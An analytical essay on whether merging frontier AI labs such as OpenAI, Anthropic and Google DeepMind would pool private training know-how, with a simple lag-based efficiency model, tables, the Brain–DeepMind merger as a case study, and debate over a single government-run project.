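Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the know-how that labs apply after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a rival that matched OpenAI's pretraining exactly could still have been far behind.

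In response to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. They can't tell which company's model predicts text better, let alone which does so with less compute. If both companies tested their models on the same text and disclosed the compute they used, outsiders could estimate the difference in efficiency, but they still wouldn't know how many of the underlying techniques the companies shared.

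### Similar accelerations at different times

METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If so, a lab with better internal AI than its rivals could build up private know-how quickly, by finding techniques faster than others could copy them.

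In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause: Anthropic's progress may have accelerated because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived late there. The writer observes that OpenAI's progress on a public capability index also roughly doubled in speed, but in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Each company sped up once, Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

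Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025 and reportedly had the basic technique working much earlier. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic needed many more months to get the full benefit, perhaps because it lacked good enough training problems, compute or experience with large runs. Those months would be a better measure of the value of OpenAI's private know-how than the time Anthropic took to reproduce the idea. But the data are sparse, and two similar changes in slope may have different causes.

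### Steady progress at DeepMind, stronger models in private

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

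That explanation fits the MIT finding that compute drives progress at the frontier. But a steady index doesn't rule out that labs are accumulating private techniques, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a lab could need more and more know-how to keep the same pace. DeepMind's account has also become less clear. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

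Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest of these models, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). OpenAI's loss record also includes an internal model that predicts text better than its latest public one.

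A stronger internal model may come from a larger training run rather than a new technique. The gap between private and public models can also grow because safety work takes longer. If a lab starts releasing models six months after finishing them instead of two, its private model will look further ahead of its public one even if its research is no faster. Both companies reportedly have such models, so neither necessarily knows much that the other doesn't.

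A lab could keep its existing know-how private for longer by holding back its models, because rivals couldn't distil them or study their behaviour for clues about how the lab trained them. Buck expects a company to do this if it pulls clearly ahead, since it would face less pressure to release its models. Companies would then learn less about each other's work from their products, which would also become a worse guide to what each company could do.

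## What a merger would still add

If rivals learn most of a lab's techniques within months anyway, a merger mainly gives the merging labs those techniques sooner. The simple model below, made for this reference as an illustration, estimates how much that is worth. Its inputs are assumptions or rough estimates.

### Turning a lag into a gain

Suppose the merging labs invent all new techniques, which together make training g times as efficient each year. Each lab produces a share s of that progress, and its rivals get each technique working L years after it does.

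After t years, all the techniques in existence would multiply efficiency by gᵗ. A single lab has every technique more than L years old, which gives it an efficiency of g^(t − L). It also has its own newer techniques, which multiply that by g^(sL). Its total efficiency is

g^(t − L) × g^(sL) = g^(t − (1 − s)L).

A merged lab would have every technique and an efficiency of gᵗ. Merging therefore moves each partner ahead by (1 − s)L years and multiplies its efficiency by g^((1 − s)L). The merged lab keeps this one-time gain, but in this model it improves no faster than its partners did before.

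For three equal labs, s is one third. If the lag is six months, each lab lacks two thirds of the last six months' progress, or four months' worth.

| Lag | Progress brought forward | Efficiency gain if g = 3 | Efficiency gain if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 days | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.44 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 16 months | 4.3 | 22 |

A g of 3 is close to the historical estimate by Ho and colleagues, and 10 is Ho's current guess for all stages of development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed a recent speed-up in OpenAI's published loss figures. The speed-up could mean that g is now above 3, though extra compute may explain part of it. The time gained does not depend on g.

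Three equal labs that put all their training compute into one model could use three times as much as any of them had alone. That is a much larger gain than the 1.44-fold gain from pooling techniques when g is 3 and the lag is six months. Pooling both would increase effective compute about 4.3-fold. Pooling techniques would add as much as pooling compute if the lag were 18 months, or about nine months if g were 10.

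### Know-how that never leaks

Some know-how may stay private until something better replaces it. Suppose this is true of a share u of all progress, which lasts three years, while the rest leaks in six months. The average lag in years is then

L = 3u + 0.5(1 − u).

Efficiency gains multiply, so the formula can use this average lag directly, as long as each technique is weighted by the logarithm of its gain. If a fifth of progress never leaks, the average lag is one year and the gain is about 2.1.

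| Share that never leaks | Average lag | Gain for three equal labs (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 1.4 |
| 10% | 9 months | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1 year | 2.1 |
| 40% | 18 months | 3.0 |
| 60% | 2 years | 4.3 |

The share of techniques that never leak matters more than how fast the others spread. If a fifth never leaked and the rest spread in one month instead of six, the gain from a merger would still be 1.6. The case studies of GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models follow techniques that did spread, so they leave most of the question open.

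Nobody has measured what share of a lab's algorithmic know-how never leaks to its rivals. Buck's view that labs have few secrets implies a low figure, while Aschenbrenner's forecast that leading labs would diverge implies a high one. METR saw some of Anthropic's confidential evidence, but an evaluator would need access to at least two labs to check which of one lab's methods the other also had, and when it got them. The evaluator would also have to estimate how much each method was worth, because ten minor tricks could matter less than one good way to filter data.

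### Duplicates, overlaps and unequal partners

The model assumes that only one lab discovers each technique. If labs often find the same things independently, each is missing fewer techniques than the formula implies. For example, if a lab has already found half of what its partners are keeping private and the lag is six months, the merger would move it ahead by two months instead of four, and its gain would fall from 1.44 to 1.20.

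Techniques may also help less when combined. The public improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested lost about a third of their combined gain, on a logarithmic scale, when used together. The same loss would reduce a 1.44-fold gain to about 1.28-fold. Partners with different strengths might lose less, since Patel and Han found the benefits of better data and better model design were mostly independent.

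A lab that originates more of the techniques gains less from pooling them. The next table shows the results for three unequal labs with a six-month lag and g = 3.

| Lab's share of new techniques | Progress brought forward | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 months | 1.25 |
| 30% | 4.2 months | 1.47 |
| 10% | 5.4 months | 1.64 |

The leader would therefore have the weakest technical reason to agree to a merger. It might mostly want chips from its partners, who would want its techniques.

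Some progress also comes from outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including latent attention, GRPO and Muon. If outsiders account for two fifths of progress and each of the three labs for a fifth, a merger can give each lab only the two fifths that come from the other two. With a six-month lag, that would move each lab forward by 2.4 months, a 1.25-fold gain.

Other effects could make the gain larger than the model predicts. Techniques that help more in larger training runs would become more valuable once the partners pooled their compute. If the benefit in Davidson's invented example kept rising at the same rate beyond 10²⁵ operations, tripling the compute would increase it from 4-fold to about 4.5-fold.

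Merged labs could also stop repeating each other's experiments. Experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI labs, according to Epoch AI, so the savings could be large. Suppose three labs each run 100 experiments a month, and 40 of those are the same at all three. Together they use 300 runs to test 220 different ideas. A merged lab could run the common experiments once and use the 80 runs it saved to test new ideas, for a total of 36% more ideas with the same compute.

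This benefit would recur every month, unlike the head start. But research would speed up by less than 36%, because labs presumably try their most promising ideas first. Some repetition is also useful, because a second team may get a method to work after the first has dropped it.

### Code, failed experiments and working teams

The right lag for the model depends on how much a lab must know before it counts as having a technique. Anthropic reportedly reproduced the basic idea of reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But if nostalgebraist is right, the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI. For three equal labs, pooling would be worth only 1.03 if every technique had a lag of two weeks, and 2.1 if the lag were a year.

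Papers, products and conversation mostly spread ideas. A merged company could also share the code that makes an idea work, the records of failed experiments and the team that built the system. This is the best argument that rivals still have much to pool. A partner whose reinforcement learning already worked at full scale could train the others' base models, and the engineers who knew the system's faults would be there to fix them.

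Records of failed experiments would be particularly useful. No departing researcher could remember everything in them, but with the full log, the new team could see which data and settings the old one had used and judge whether a method deserved another try.

But much of this knowledge is specific to the lab that produced it. Code that divides a model among thousands of Google's own chips would need extensive rewriting to run well on Nvidia's. A data filter that one lab tuned for its own models may remove text that another lab's models would benefit from. The merged lab would also have to decide whose code to keep, and engineers who had spent years with the other system would have to learn a new one.

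That work could use up the head start. If reorganisation took five months from all three labs and the lag were six months, they would end up a month behind where they would have been without a merger. If the lag were two years, they would end up 11 months ahead. The partners could lose less time by sharing ideas and data recipes immediately and keeping their training systems separate, but they would then get less of the benefit that only a merger can provide.

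A lasting slowdown would also cancel the gain. If the merged lab did research 10% more slowly than its partners had, it would lose a four-month head start over 40 months.

### Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

The closest real example took place inside Google, which combined DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023. Google had owned DeepMind, in London, since 2014, but ran it separately from Brain, its AI group in California. The new unit, Google DeepMind (2023), explained that it needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify its decisions.

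Dean had argued for the change in a half-page memo. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he recalls that Google was dividing its compute and spreading its best ideas across teams that "weren't really collaborating". A year after the merger, he said it had given Google "a better set of ideas to build on" and let it concentrate its compute on one large effort, Gemini (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*).

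Dean's account is good evidence that two strong groups can have useful ideas to pool. It also shows that common ownership doesn't spread those ideas by itself. Brain and DeepMind had belonged to the same company for nine years, and neither trade-secret law nor non-compete agreements stopped them from sharing ideas. But Dean had wanted the merger and helped lead the result, and he didn't estimate how much of the benefit came from ideas. In the same conversation, Noam Shazeer emphasised how many people and how much compute a large model needs.

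Dean also describes looking at DeepMind's code when Google was considering buying the company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had reviewed nearly all of it, explained the ideas as they went through the files. DeepMind then had about 55 or 60 employees. A frontier lab now has far more code than one person could explain this way, so a partner that received all the files would need help from many of the people who wrote them.

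Combining the teams took effort. The Information's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* described two groups with "distinct cultures and code" that were still settling differences over everything from remote work to code as hundreds of people hurried to finish Gemini. Dean says the eight-hour time difference between London and California made collaboration harder. Google nonetheless released the first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the merger.

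Tensions continued after the release. The Decoder relayed insiders' reports that the merger had not gone smoothly and that Demis Hassabis, who led the combined lab, was "deeply frustrated" with it and with Google's focus on commercial products. In 2024, two people described growing fatigue under pressure to deliver products, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

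Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its rivals in November 2025, but by August 2026 the company was behind again. CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* gives Reuters' account of why. Two sources said limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left programming short of resources. Four said bureaucracy had slowed releases. Google declined to comment on those claims.

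Much of the trouble seems to have come from Google's priorities. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who traced the problem to the summer of 2025. The engineer said Google had concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead in programming and agents. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in those areas.

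These accounts show that pooling two groups' know-how and compute wasn't enough to keep Google ahead of smaller competitors. They don't show that the merger failed, because nobody knows how Brain and DeepMind would have done separately, and a company of Google's size would have had plenty of bureaucracy without the merger.

Rival companies would have more to share than Brain and DeepMind did, since those two groups had the same owner and had published much of their work. Rivals would probably also have more differences to work out, because they use different chips, code and security rules and have spent years competing.

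### How secrecy would change a state-run lab

A government that merged the leading labs would probably want to keep their techniques from other countries. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that this would require researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with thorough vetting, strict limits on sharing information and much less freedom to leave. The lab would also have to tightly restrict its use of outside software and services.

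He accepts that this would slow research. He argues that a 10% slowdown could hurt one company in competition with others, but that the United States would be better off progressing at 90% of its former speed and keeping the results than letting rivals steal everything.

The same measures could slow the spread of know-how into the lab. Its researchers could still read papers and download open-weight models, but they could talk less freely with the people who made them. Muon spread partly because engineers could switch it on in PyTorch with one setting. A state-run lab might have to inspect such software first or write its own version.

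Hiring would be harder too. Epoch AI points out that researchers often move from universities to labs with more compute, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Many of them might not get a security clearance, and others might not want a job that restricted their freedom to leave.

Aschenbrenner would expect to lose little this way, because he thinks that almost all frontier progress happens inside the labs and that academia is "surprisingly irrelevant". But the big labs still follow the academic literature, as Epoch AI notes, and Chinese companies have published several important methods since he wrote.

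The model can be extended to show the effect on the lab's lead. Suppose a merged lab originates 60% of new progress and outsiders, treated as one group, originate 40%. The lab lacks the outsiders' most recent techniques, and they lack its own. Its lead is therefore

lead = 0.6 × outward lag − 0.4 × inward lag.

| | Outward lag | Inward lag | Lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | 6 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |
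| Strict security | 12 months | 9 months | 3.6 months |
| Strict security, lab invents 10% less | 12 months | 9 months | 2.9 months |

With these invented lags, strict security triples the lab's lead, although the lab knows less than it otherwise would. Even if the lab also invents 10% less, its lead is still more than double what it would be with ordinary security. Outsiders fall behind partly because they can no longer copy the lab as quickly. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument if the government mainly wants a lead over other countries. Strict security doesn't help a government that wants the fastest possible progress, because it would slow both the lab and the outsiders.

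The result would change if security delayed incoming techniques more than outgoing ones. If spies still got through and kept the outward lag at six months, while the inward lag rose to 12, the lab would end up 1.2 months behind.

Secrecy could also leave less outside work to borrow. If a state-run lab kept its results entirely secret, outsiders would have fewer discoveries to improve on and publish. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 method after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and other labs could then learn from DeepSeek's failures.

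### Arguments about a single national project

People debating whether to merge labs under a government have paid more attention to chips, security and power than to pooled techniques. Such a project is often compared to the Manhattan Project, though Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines combining all Western work on artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, into one project. It predicts that pooled compute would speed up development, but doesn't list pooled techniques among the reasons for a speedup. It also predicts more bureaucracy and possibly less innovation, and leaves open whether the project would be faster overall.

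Leaving techniques out of the calculation is reasonable if the lag is short and little know-how stays private. For three equal labs with a six-month lag, tripling the compute adds more than pooling techniques. But if 40% of progress never leaked, techniques would add as much as the compute, and Forethought's calculation would leave out about half of the potential speed-up.

Forethought warns that China might respond by merging its own labs. Chinese labs would probably gain less from pooling techniques than American labs would, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish their model designs and much of their training methods. They could still gain from sharing their chips, unpublished data work and records of failed experiments.

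A merger would also change what a spy could steal. Forethought notes that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If its researchers shared everything, one disloyal employee could reveal methods from all the former labs. Strictly limiting what each researcher could see would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce the benefit of pooling the labs' knowledge.

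A single project would also lose the benefit of rivals whose success can reveal when a lab has chosen the wrong priorities. Google could see that it was behind in programming because Anthropic and OpenAI had released better tools. If all three had belonged to one organisation that made Google's choice, there might have been no competitor to show it what it was missing. Forethought thinks competition can also encourage labs to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, which would give everyone more to learn from.

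Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. That objection would remain even if pooling techniques brought larger gains, and it could become stronger because the project would be further ahead of everyone else.

A government could also merge only part of the labs' work, such as pretraining, and let them compete on post-training. The labs would then pool their data recipes and their experience of large training runs. They would keep their reinforcement learning methods separate and still have a reason to look for better ones.
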